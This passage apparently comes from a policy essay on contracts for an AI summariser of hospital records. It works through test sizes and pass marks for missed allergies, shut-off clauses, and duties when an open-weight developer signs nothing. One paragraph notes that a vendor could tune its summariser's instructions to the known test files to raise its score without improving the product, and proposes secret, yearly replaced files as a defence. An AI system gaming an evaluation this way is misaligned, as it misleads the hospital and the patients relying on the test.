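The companies can agree on a test and a pass mark for summaries, even though nobody can define a good summary as exactly as a carmaker can specify a circuit. For allergies, C could prepare artificial patient files that each mention one allergy once, and count how many allergies the summariser misses.

If the summariser misses a fraction p of such allergies, the chance that it misses none in n files is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose D wants a product that misses 0.5% to have no more than a 5% chance of passing. If C may not miss any, it needs about 600 files, since 0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. But this test is harsh on good products. One that misses only 0.1% would fail it almost half the time. If the companies allow one miss, the chance of passing is

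(1 − p)ⁿ + n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

and C needs about 950 files, the number in the draft.

| Test | A product that misses 0.5% passes | A product that misses 0.1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 600 files, no misses allowed | 5% of the time | 55% of the time |
| 950 files, one miss allowed | 5% of the time | 75% of the time |

To do the calculation, D has to decide how many missed allergies it will tolerate. D can't realistically choose zero, because no finite test can prove that the product never misses one, and doctors who read forty pages themselves miss things too. This is why one missed allergy that harms nobody doesn't trigger the shut-off in the draft. If it did, C might have to switch off a product that was performing as agreed.

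C could still raise its test score without improving the product, for instance by adjusting its instructions until the summariser handles those particular files. D can reduce this risk by keeping some test files secret and replacing them every year.

The objection still holds for faults that nobody foresaw. A contract can set limits for missed allergies, invented diagnoses and answers to dangerous questions, but it can't list every way a fine-tuned model might behave badly, and alignment testing is partly meant to find behaviour that nobody expected. The general questions that A gives B will catch some of this behaviour. For the rest, the hospital depends on logs, pooled reports and the shut-off, which work even if the companies did not foresee the fault.

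### When the developer never signs

If A has published its weights and B has just downloaded them, A won't sign anything, but some of the draft still works. C can still keep logs, collect reports and shut the product off. The notice of model changes becomes unnecessary, because A can't change B's copy. B has to take over the base tests, as the company that brought the model into the chain.

The Cloud Security Alliance similarly marks the control on assessing open models as "Not Applicable" to model providers and leaves it to application companies, orchestration companies and customers. Excusing the developer altogether goes too far, even though these other parties can test the model, because the developer knows more about it than anyone else and can publish a safety manual without knowing who will read it. Partnership on AI expected developers of open models to supply guidance and have a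 policy for withdrawing a model, although it acknowledged they can't shut down systems that others have built from released weights.

Teichmann also proposes an online clearinghouse where developers post model cards, risk analyses and instructions, mainly to help small firms and open-source users. If fine-tuners could subscribe to warnings and report faults there, A could reach companies it has never heard of. A cloud host could also sign the agreement in A's place. A host that runs an open model for hundreds of customers can test it once for all of them, pool their reports and stop serving it if it proves dangerous. The host would presumably charge for this, and it couldn't help companies that run the model on their own servers.

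Neither arrangement obliges anyone to repair the base model. If A's training causes the omissions, B can try to correct them with more fine-tuning, and C can copy allergies from the structured record or switch to another model. But no company has promised to find the cause or publish a corrected version, so the objection stands on this point. To be honest, the companies would have to state in the agreement that nobody is accountable for repairing the base model, so that hospital D knows before it buys.
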